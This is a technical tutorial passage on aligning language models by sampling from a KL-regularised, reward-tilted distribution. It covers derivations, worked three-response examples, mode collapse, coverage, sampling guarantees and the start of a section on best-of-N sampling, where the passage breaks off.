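# Aligning language models by sampling from a reward-tilted distribution

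## The reward-tilted distribution that alignment aims at

For any prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the user sees one response sampled from this distribution. The model learns the distribution from vast amounts of human writing, which supplies fluency and knowledge but also insults, falsehoods and prejudice. Aligning the model means shifting probability towards responses people prefer while keeping the fluency and knowledge.

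Developers mostly do this by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. They can also leave the weights unchanged, generate candidate outputs from the original model, score them, and keep, discard or revise them until the result behaves like a draw from a better distribution. Both approaches require a definition of that better distribution. The usual choice is the reward-tilted distribution, which multiplies the original model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the output's reward score. This distribution is also the optimum of the objective behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known fine-tuning method.

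### The objective and its solution

The base model $\pi_0$ is the language model before alignment, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability it gives to a response $y$. The prompt stays fixed throughout, so we omit it from the notation. The reward model $r$ scores a response to the prompt. It is usually a network trained to predict which of two texts a human would prefer, so its score is a proxy for the quality people care about. For now, we take the score as given.

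The KL-regularised objective rates any candidate distribution $\pi$ by its expected reward, minus a charge for moving away from the base model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the log-ratio of a response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under the base model, averaged over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite if $\pi$ puts any probability on a response that the base model never produces. The coefficient $\beta>0$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a small $\beta$ lets $\pi$ pursue reward more strongly. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that large-scale post-training recipes still use this objective heavily.

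The maximum has a closed form, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. Put both terms under one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Its sum is the normalising constant $Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over base-model responses. Dividing by $Z$ gives the target

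$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) derives the solution by this substitution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula by using a Lagrange multiplier and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero. Maximising expected reward subject to a cap on the KL from the base model also gives an exponential tilt, a result that *$S^3$* (2026) traces to work by Donsker and Varadhan in 1975.

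The identity locates the maximum and also gives the shortfall of any distribution $\pi$, which is $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) conclude that, in practice, doing well on the regularised objective is the same problem as sampling approximately from $\pi^*$.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. C has the highest reward, but the base model almost never produces it.

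With $\beta=1$ the tilting factors are $e^0=1$, $e^1=2.718$ and $e^3=20.09$. Multiplying the base probabilities by these factors gives 0.700, 0.788 and 0.201, which sum to $Z=1.689$. Dividing by $Z$ gives target probabilities of 0.414, 0.467 and 0.119. Expected reward rises from 0.32 under the base model to 0.823, at a KL of 0.299. The objective is therefore $0.823-0.299=0.524$, which equals $\log Z$, as expected. A distribution that always returned C would get the full reward of 3 but have a KL of $\log 100=4.605$, so its objective would be $-1.605$, which is lower than the base model's 0.32.

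Other values of $\beta$ give other targets:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.320 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.640 | 0.341 | 0.019 | 0.399 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.467 | 0.119 | 0.823 | 0.299 |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.312 | 0.587 | 2.071 | 2.215 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 2.979 | 4.513 |

As $\beta$ grows, every factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ approaches 1 and the target approaches the base model. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the target approaches the base model restricted to the highest-reward responses. If several responses tie, they keep their relative probabilities under the base model. When the reward is binary, valid or invalid, this limit is the base model with the invalid outputs filtered out.

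### What goes wrong without the KL term

Setting $\beta$ to exactly zero removes the base model from the objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) start from this case in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Maximising expected reward alone puts all the probability on the best response, or splits it arbitrarily among the best few if they tie, so a model that used to produce varied text ends up repeating a handful of outputs.

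This problem is separate from a bad reward model or poor exploration during training. Even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, the optimum is a single response, because any probability on the second-best response lowers the average reward. Korbak and colleagues cite reports of the symptoms, less fluent and less diverse text, in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation. They argue that a full distribution is useful even when a task such as translation or summarisation seems to need only the best output, because it lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and because methods that draw on the whole distribution often do better than choosing the single most probable output.

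### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues then argue that the KL term, besides limiting this tendency, turns the problem into Bayesian inference. The base model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, which is the base model updated with the reward's information about good responses.

To take this literally, $\exp(r/\beta)$ has to be a probability, so rewards cannot be positive. If rewards have an upper bound, subtracting a large enough constant from every reward meets this condition, and it changes $Z$ but not $\pi^*$. After subtracting 3 from each reward in the example, a judge who approves responses with probability $\exp(r/\beta)$ would approve A with probability $e^{-3}=0.050$, B with probability $e^{-2}=0.135$, and C always. The judge would approve a random base-model response with probability 0.084. An approved response would be C with probability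 $0.01/0.084=0.119$, which is the target probability. In Korbak and colleagues' example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so at $\beta=1$ the target is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

Fine-tuning approximates $\pi^*$. By the identity above, adjusting a model's weights to raise $J$ is the same as reducing the KL divergence from the model to $\pi^*$. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means choosing the distribution closest to the posterior from a restricted family, in this case the distributions that the network can represent. Sampling methods approximate the same posterior by drawing from it without fitting new weights. The simplest is filtering, which discards an unacceptable response and samples again.

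The argument separates choosing a target from reaching it, which is useful for comparing methods. A system can fail because $\pi^*$ does not capture what people want or because the algorithm produces a distribution other than $\pi^*$, and the two failures have different remedies. The choice of target is also wider than the exponential form suggests. If a chatbot must never swear, one can multiply the base probability by 0 for any text with a swear word and by 1 for all other text, so that texts without swear words keep their probabilities relative to one another.

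Korbak and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for alignment. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term, while methods that minimise a divergence but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF, so the divergence must be what makes RLHF work. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) develops the point and shows that RLHF is a special case of matching a target distribution. The mathematics is sound, but it is less clear how useful the new frame is. The 2022 paper acknowledges that it gives little guidance on settings such as $\beta$. It also does not explain why expected reward grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL throughout RLHF training. This relationship does hold for a weak tilt. When $\beta$ is large, the gain in reward is close to $v/\beta$ and the KL is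 close to $v/2\beta^2$, where $v$ is the variance of the reward under the base model, so the gain is about $\sqrt{2v\,\mathrm{KL}}$. But this explains only the start of the curve, and only for distributions that match the target.

### A target can itself be collapsed

The 2022 paper presents the KL term as the cure for collapse. Later work qualifies this. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, look at the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the target, in which $Z$ cancels:

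$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta}\right).$$

The odds between two responses change exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At $\beta=0.001$, an example of weak regularisation, a lead of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The target distribution then puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so an algorithm that samples from it exactly will show almost no diversity. When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, and their odds are the same as under the base model at every $\beta$. In mathematics and code, every correct answer typically gets the same score, so a rare correct solution stays as rare relative to a common one as it was in the base model.

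They propose changing the target so that all good responses are equally probable, by raising the reward of those to which the base model assigns low probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective, which the KL term only counteracts, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability.

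Fine-tuning can itself cause further collapse. For binary rewards, the small-$\beta$ target is the filtered base model, which may be diverse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network often cannot represent that distribution, so training moves towards one it can represent, which puts nearly all the probability on a few valid outputs. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction. If it holds, a collapsed fine-tuned model does not show that its target was collapsed.

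KL regularisation therefore preserves diversity at moderate $\beta$ but not at small $\beta$. In the three-response example, C becomes more probable than A once $\beta$ falls below 0.71, and more probable than B below 0.59. At $\beta = 0.25$, C has nearly all the probability.

### Why the target is hard to sample

One can compute $Z$ by hand for three responses, but for real text the sum runs over every possible response. One of the small models that Rohatgi and colleagues tested has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are more than $10^{165}$ sequences of just 32 tokens. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that $Z$ also differs for each prompt. A value computed for one prompt therefore can't be reused for another.

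Comparing two finished responses is easy, since their ratio does not involve $Z$. Generating a response from scratch is the hard part. A language model produces text one token at a time, and the reward only exists once the text is complete. To sample from $\pi^*$ in that order, one needs to know at each step how promising every possible next token is, averaged over all the ways the response might continue. The look-ahead value of a partial response $y_{1:h}$ (its first $h$ tokens) is exactly this average:

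$$V(y_{1:h})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\exp(r(y)/\beta)\,\big|\,y_{1:h}\big].$$

For the empty response it equals $Z$, and for a complete response it equals $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Papers also call it a twist or a value function.

Add up the target probabilities of all responses that begin with $y_{1:h}$, and the total is $\pi_0(y_{1:h})\,V(y_{1:h})/Z$. Divide this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter, and $Z$ cancels:

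$$\pi^*(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})=\pi_0(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\;\frac{V(y_{1:h})}{V(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

This factorisation is exact. Each step multiplies the base model's probability for each next token by the look-ahead value of the prefix that token would create, then renormalises over the vocabulary.

To see it at work, give the three responses two tokens each. A begins with token $s$, while B and C both begin with token $t$ and differ in the second token. The base model picks $t$ with probability 0.30. Since A has reward 0, $V(s)=1$. After $t$ the base model produces B 29 times out of 30, so

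$$V(t)=\frac{0.29\times 2.718+0.01\times 20.09}{0.30}=3.297.$$

The target therefore assigns $t$ a probability of $0.30\times 3.297/1.689=0.586$. Given $t$, the probability of C is $(1/30)\times 20.09/3.297=0.203$. The product is again 0.119. Here $V$ averages the exponential of the reward. Exponentiating the average reward after $t$, which is 1.067, gives 2.906 instead of 3.297. This undervalues the prefix because it gives too little weight to the rare continuation with a high reward.

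The look-ahead value $V$ of a prefix is the average, under the base model, of the values one token later. Taking $\beta\log V$ turns this recursion into a soft version of the Bellman equation from dynamic programming. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the soft average becomes a maximum over the continuations that the base model can produce. Running the recursion backwards over $10^{165}$ sequences is infeasible. According to *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026), sampling takes time linear in the length of the response when exact values are available for every prefix, and is typically intractable without guidance. In practice, people train a network to estimate $V$, and the estimates contain errors.

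Much recent work on generation starts from this sampling problem. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) frames steering a language model as sampling from a tilted distribution, where a non-negative reward replaces $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the multiplier. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) also treats reasoning as sampling whole chains of reasoning from a tilted distribution, with the base model as the prior.

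### Coverage, the price of a sample

How hard the problem is depends on how far the target's probabilities exceed the base model's. Coverage measures this through the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)=\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$. Its worst-case form is the largest ratio over all responses,

$$C_{\max}=\max_y \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

In the example the ratios for A, B and C are 0.59, 1.61 and 11.9, so worst-case coverage is 11.9. The average form is the mean ratio over responses from the target:

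$$C_{\mathrm{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]=0.414\times0.59+0.467\times1.61+0.119\times11.9=2.41.$$

Average coverage equals one plus the $\chi^2$-divergence, another standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Average coverage cannot exceed the worst case, and here it is much smaller because C has an extreme ratio but only 12% of the target's probability. The KL from the base model averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it is even less sensitive to extreme values.

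If we draw responses from the base model until the judge from the Bayesian reading approves one, the approved response is an exact sample from $\pi^*$. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, and the average number of draws it takes equals the worst-case coverage. The approval rate is 0.084, so it takes 11.9 draws on average. At $\beta=0.5$ it takes 58.7, while the average coverage is 34.8. More generally, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) warns that for rewards with maximum $R_{\max}$, simulating the KL-regularised target this way can take on the order of $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ draws.

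A hard constraint can require many samples even for a short text. Rohatgi and colleagues prompted a small model for a one-sentence, 32-token story without the letter "e", and only 6 of 10,000 responses met the constraint. When the tilt is all-or-nothing, every permitted response has the same ratio of tilted to original probability, which is one divided by the fraction of responses that meet the constraint. Both forms of coverage are therefore about 1,700.

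Look-ahead values can reduce the amount of sampling needed because they let one reject single tokens instead of complete responses. Suppose a base model writes 32-letter strings, choosing each letter from three equally likely options, and the target forbids one of the three. At each position the target raises a permitted letter's probability from 1/3 to 1/2, a ratio of 1.5. Over 32 letters these ratios multiply to about 431,000, which is the expected number of complete strings one would have to draw to find one without the forbidden letter. With exact look-ahead values, one can reject a forbidden letter as soon as it appears, which takes an average of 1.5 draws per position, or 48 letters in all. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that an algorithm without scores for partial responses cannot in general do much better than drawing and rejecting whole ones.

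## What it means to guarantee high reward and high likelihood

When a paper claims that its sampler guarantees text with high reward and high likelihood, the claim could mean any of three things. It could mean that the expected reward is at least one number and the KL from the base model is at most another. It could mean that the sampler's distribution lies within some stated distance of the target $\pi^*$. Or it could mean that the one response a user receives will score above a threshold and not be extremely improbable under the base model. A bound on the distance to $\pi^*$ implies bounds on expected reward and KL, provided it uses the right distance, but neither kind of guarantee implies much about a single response.

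### Closeness in KL controls both averages

Taking logarithms in the formula for the target expresses the reward through the two distributions:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Most of what follows comes from averaging this equation over different distributions. Over an arbitrary $\pi$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)+\beta\log Z.$$

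This rearranges the earlier identity that a distribution's shortfall in the regularised objective equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, a sampler that always returns C has a KL of $\log(1/0.119)=2.129$ from the target. This KL equals the gap between the optimum of 0.524 and the sampler's objective of $-1.605$.

A small shortfall in a combined objective could still hide a bad trade, with much lower reward offset by a smaller KL from the base model. Pinsker's inequality rules this out. It says that the total variation distance between two distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Suppose rewards lie in an interval of width $R$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)=\varepsilon$. Then the expected reward under $\pi$ differs from the target's by at most $R\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. Subtracting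 the averaged equation for $\pi^*$ from the one for $\pi$ deals with the other half:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)=\varepsilon+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta}.$$

So the KL from the base model also stays close to the target's. In the example, $R=3$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the expected reward is within 0.22 of the target's 0.823, and the KL from the base model is within 0.23 of the target's 0.299. These worst-case bounds are rather loose, but both go to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

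Such a theorem may allow a large KL to the target when $\beta$ is small, because a bound of $\eta$ on the shortfall only bounds the KL by $\eta/\beta$. In one example from Rohatgi and colleagues, responses are strings of $H$ random bits, the reward is the fraction of ones, and $\beta=1/H$. A sampler that ignores the reward loses only about 0.12 in the objective, however long the strings are. Its KL from the target is about $0.12H$. For strings of 100 bits, that is about 12, and the two distributions barely overlap.

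### Total variation misses rare, implausible strings

Many theorems about sampling algorithms bound the total variation distance to $\pi^*$ instead. If that distance is $\delta$, the sampler's expected reward differs from the target's by at most $R\delta$. In the example, a sampler within 0.01 of the target loses at most 0.03 in expected reward.

A small total variation distance from the target does not similarly keep a sampler's KL from the base model close to the target's. Suppose a sampler draws from $\pi^*$ 99% of the time and prints a fixed string of 1,000 junk tokens the other 1%, where each token has probability 1/100,000 under the base model. The sampler is within 0.01 of the target in total variation. But the base model's log-probability for the junk string is about $-11{,}513$, so the string adds about $0.01\times 11{,}508=115$ to the KL.

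A cap on the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ closes the gap. Any method that returns one of $N$ draws from the base model has such a cap. It can return $y$ only if $y$ is among the draws, which happens with probability at most $N\pi_0(y)$, so the ratio is at most $N$ and the KL from the base model is at most $\log N$. An algorithm that changes token probabilities during generation needs a separate argument to establish a cap.

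Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a guarantee of the total variation kind. Their sampler generates an output in steps, which may be tokens or the denoising steps of a diffusion model, and accepts or rejects the base model's proposal at each step using an estimate of the log look-ahead value. Rewards must lie between $-B_0$ and $B_0$. If every accept-or-reject decision follows the estimates exactly, the distance to $\pi^*$ is at most

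$$\tfrac12 e^{2B_0/\beta}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \mathrm{MSE}_t},$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the mean squared error of the estimates at step $t$ on base-model outputs. A further term covers the error from deliberately rejecting less often to save computation, which the user controls with a parameter.

The theorem holds for a finite amount of computation, while existing analyses of comparable methods, according to Madhow and colleagues, need the number of candidates to grow without limit. But the bound multiplies the square root of the summed errors by a large factor, about 202 when $B_0=3$ and $\beta=1$, so certifying a distance of 0.1 requires that square root to be below 0.0005. A learned value network is unlikely to be that accurate on real text, though the actual error may be far smaller than the bound. In their experiment with a diffusion language model and a fixed prompt, the method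 matched best-of-N (draw N responses and keep the highest-scoring one) with 20–40% fewer queries to the base model.

### What an exact sample from the target gives you

Suppose the sampler is perfect. The target's own guarantees come from the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, which increases with the reward. For all responses that score $t$ or less, the ratio is at most $e^{t/\beta}/Z$, and therefore

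$$\pi^*(r\le t)\;\le\;\frac{e^{t/\beta}}{Z}\,\pi_0(r\le t).$$

Responses that score above the break-even score, $\beta\log Z$, gain probability, and those below it lose probability. The break-even score is never lower than the base model's average reward, so every response that scores below that average becomes less likely. In the example, the break-even score is 0.524 at $\beta=1$, and A, with a reward of 0, keeps 59% of its base probability. At $\beta=0.5$, A keeps 14.5%.

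Each further drop of $\beta$ in the score divides the surviving fraction by $e$, so the fraction never reaches zero. If 1% of base-model responses are harmful and all of them score $5\beta$ below break-even, the target produces a harmful response with probability $0.01\times e^{-5}$, or about 67 times in a million. That is a large improvement, but a widely used system would still produce harmful responses regularly.

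The same ratio limits what can go wrong in ways the reward model was not built to notice. Let $E$ be any event, such as the response containing a private address. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, then

$$\pi^*(E)\;\le\;\frac{e^{r_{\max}/\beta}}{Z}\,\pi_0(E).$$

When some response attains the maximum, this factor is the worst-case coverage, which is also the expected number of base-model draws that rejection sampling needs per exact sample. In the example it is 11.9 at $\beta=1$ and 99 at $\beta=0.25$. An event with base probability one in a million can therefore rise to at most 12 in a million at $\beta=1$ and 99 in a million at $\beta=0.25$. Pursuing reward more strongly increases the number of draws and loosens the bound on an event's probability by the same factor.

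A bound on the KL alone is far weaker here. Some distributions with the same KL as the target at $\beta=1$ raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 3.2%, because an average of log-ratios allows a large ratio on a small part of the distribution. Bounding total variation doesn't help with rare events either. A sampler within 0.01 of $\pi^*$ in total variation can give $E$ a probability 0.01 higher than the target does, and 0.01 alone is ten thousand times the base rate.

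### Promises about a single response

None of these results guarantees that the next response will be good. To guarantee that, a system has to check the response before returning it.

In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) build a response out of short segments. They accept a candidate segment with probability $\exp((r-\tau)/\beta)$, capped at 1, where $r$ scores the text so far and $\tau$ is a threshold. At any positive $\beta$, this rule can accept segments that score below the threshold, although the paper says it ensures rewards no lower than the threshold. A segment that falls short by $\beta$ has a 37% chance of acceptance. If 99% of the base model's candidates fall short by that much and 1% clear the threshold, 97% of accepted segments are below it. Li and colleagues do explain that $\beta$ sets the tolerance for low-reward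 segments, and that the rule becomes a fixed threshold only as $\beta$ goes to zero.

A strict guarantee is possible if the sampler draws complete responses from the base model and returns the first one whose reward is at least $t$ and whose base log-probability is at least $\ell$. Both numbers can be computed for a finished response, so every returned response meets both thresholds. Sampling takes more draws on average as fewer base-model responses pass, and there may be none that pass. In the three-response example, no response has both a reward of at least 2 and a base probability of at least 0.05, so the loop would run forever. When the loop does stop, the output follows the base model's distribution conditioned on passing both tests, which generally differs from $\pi^*$.

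A threshold on log-probability also makes clear how little the KL says about likelihood. The KL measures departure from the base model, and the base model itself, at a KL of zero, produces responses that are individually very improbable. If it assigns each token of a 200-token answer a log-probability of about $-1$, the answer as a whole has probability $e^{-200}$. The exact relation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi_0(y)]=-H(\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

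where the entropy $H(\pi)$ is the average of $-\log\pi(y)$ and measures how spread out $\pi$ is. Average log-likelihood can fall because $\pi$ moves away from the base model or because $\pi$ becomes more varied. In the example at $\beta=1$, it falls from $-0.655$ under the base model to $-1.273$ under the target. The KL accounts for 0.299 of the drop and higher entropy for the remaining 0.319.

Higher likelihood is not always better either, since the most probable strings are often dull. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, review earlier studies in which people's ratings of a text rose with its probability up to a point and then fell. One study placed the turning point near the entropy of human-written text.

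### Reward and likelihood pull against each other

Tan and colleagues also prove something about the two quantities together. Rearranging the formula for the target gives $\log\pi_0(y)+r(y)/\beta=\log\pi^*(y)+\log Z$. Now draw $N$ responses from $\pi^*$ and average. The average of $\log\pi^*(y)$ settles at $-H(\pi^*)$, so for large $N$

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\pi_0(y_i)+\frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{i=1}^N r(y_i)\;\approx\;\log Z-H(\pi^*).$$

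The right-hand side is a constant, equal to $-0.450$ in the example at $\beta=1$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the left-hand side differs from it by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\mathrm{Var}(\log\pi^*(y))/(N\varepsilon^2)$. The proof requires the entropy and this variance to be finite, and Tan and colleagues show that both are finite for Transformer language models. So among typical batches of samples, one whose average reward is higher by 1 has an average base log-likelihood lower by about $1/\beta$.

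They test this first on an artificial language of 1,000 strings, with probabilities tuned so that likelier strings also tend to have higher rewards. The rank correlation between likelihood and reward is $+0.43$ across single strings. Across typical batches of 100,000 samples, the correlation between average log-likelihood and average reward is $-0.92$. They then generate 2,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned with RLHF, under each of 25 combinations of temperature and truncation rule. They measure reward with the reward model used in its training, and likelihood with the model as it was before RLHF. The rank correlation across single answers is again positive, at $+0.38$, while the correlation across batches is strongly negative, at $-0.93$.

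The reversal is easy to overinterpret because it arises from comparing batches that differ by more than chance. When draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the batch averages of two quantities have exactly the same correlation as the quantities have in single draws, whatever the batch size. So if likelier strings tend to score higher, likelier batches from repeated runs of one sampler will tend to score higher too. In the artificial language, Tan and colleagues spread the batches evenly over ten bands of average log-likelihood and then looked at the typical ones. With Llama 2, they changed the decoding settings and resampled each setting's 2,000 batches from the same 2,000 answers, so the 50,000 points amount to roughly 25 independent ones.

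The practical finding is narrower than the theorem's name suggests, because changing the temperature or truncation of a fixed aligned model mostly trades likelihood against reward along a line. In these experiments, higher temperatures gave less likely text with higher average reward. Getting more of both requires changing the base model, the reward or $\beta$, all of which can change the constant.

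### How much reward a given KL can buy

A guarantee about averages should also say how much reward is available. Averaging the equation for $r(y)$ over $\pi^*$ gives $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+\beta\log Z$. Averaging it over $\pi_0$ gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$. The difference is the reward gain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\big].$$

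Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove this identity in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the example at $\beta=1$, the gain is $0.823-0.320=0.503$, and the two KL terms are 0.299 and 0.204. The identity requires no assumption about the shape of the reward distribution.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that it disproves the belief that reward grows with the square root of the KL. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had shown that the square root is an upper bound on this growth when the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base model. A sub-Gaussian reward has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance $\sigma^2$. More precisely, the average of $\exp(\lambda(r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]))$ is at most $\exp(\lambda^2\sigma^2/2)$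 for every $\lambda$.

The ceiling follows from the regularised objective in a few steps. No distribution has an objective above $\beta\log Z$. With $\lambda=1/\beta$, the sub-Gaussian condition says that $\beta\log Z$ is at most the base model's average reward plus $\sigma^2/2\beta$. So for any $\pi$ and any $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]\le\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

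The right-hand side is smallest at $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$. Mroueh stresses that no better algorithm can exceed this bound. Only a base model whose rewards have heavier tails allows more, and for one such class of tails he adds a term proportional to the KL. Because the bound is an upper limit, it doesn't guarantee any reward.

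The identity is consistent with the law when rewards under the base model are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying a normal density by $e^{r/\beta}$ raises its mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its variance unchanged, so the gain is $\sigma^2/\beta$. The KL between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared difference in means divided by $2\sigma^2$, which here is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ in either direction. The identity then gives the same gain, $\beta\times 2\times\sigma^2/2\beta^2=\sigma^2/\beta$, and this equals $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)}$ exactly at every $\beta$.

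So the square-root law is a special case of the identity, and the ceiling that Monteiro Paes and colleagues call non-achievable is achieved. The two formulas look incompatible because of the $\beta$ in front of the brackets, but $\beta$ isn't constant along the curve of best trade-offs. It shrinks as the KL grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ in the normal case.

They are right that the law isn't universal. The three-response example has a skewed reward with variance $v=0.278$, and here the square root fits only a weak tilt:

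| β | KL(π*‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π*) | Reward gain | √(2v·KL(π*‖π₀)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.299 | 0.204 | 0.503 | 0.408 |
| 0.5 | 2.215 | 1.288 | 1.751 | 1.109 |
| 0.25 | 4.513 | 6.125 | 2.659 | 1.583 |

The gains in the table exceed the last column without violating Mroueh's theorem, because the $\sigma^2$ of a skewed reward can be much larger than its variance. For any reward in an interval of width 3, $\sigma^2=2.25$ is always large enough. With $\beta=1$, this gives an upper bound of 1.16, more than twice the actual gain of 0.503.

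For forecasting, Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a second formula, which holds for any score $r'$, whether or not it is the one that defines the target:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r']-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r']=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(r',\,\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right).$$

The right-hand side involves only averages over base-model responses, so one can estimate the gain before building any aligned sampler, and a similar estimate gives the KL. In the paper's experiments on summarisation and safety, the estimate of the gain usually settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, but it settled more slowly at small $\beta$. The example shows why, since a hundred draws from the base model miss C 37% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$, a typical sample without C would put the gain at about 0.46, when the true figure is 1.75.

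Every guarantee above concerns the score that defines the target. If $r'$ is the true reward, the covariance formula gives the gain in actual quality, which can be negative. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives C a score of 3 when its true reward is $-3$, but scores A and B correctly. At $\beta=1$, an exact sampler still achieves an expected score of 0.823 at a KL of 0.299, but the expected true reward falls from 0.26 to 0.11.

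## Best-of-N sampling and its softened version

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ independent responses from the base model, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no training or look-ahead values, and the draws can run in parallel. Although the procedure doesn't involve $\beta$, it also tilts the base model's distribution. The tilt depends on how a response's score ranks among base-model responses rather than on its size.

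### A tilt by rank

Sort all possible responses from lowest to highest reward and lay them end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its base probability. A uniform random number then picks a response exactly as the base model would, and the best of $N$ responses is the one under the largest of $N$ such numbers. The largest is below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

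$$\pi_N(y)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N,$$

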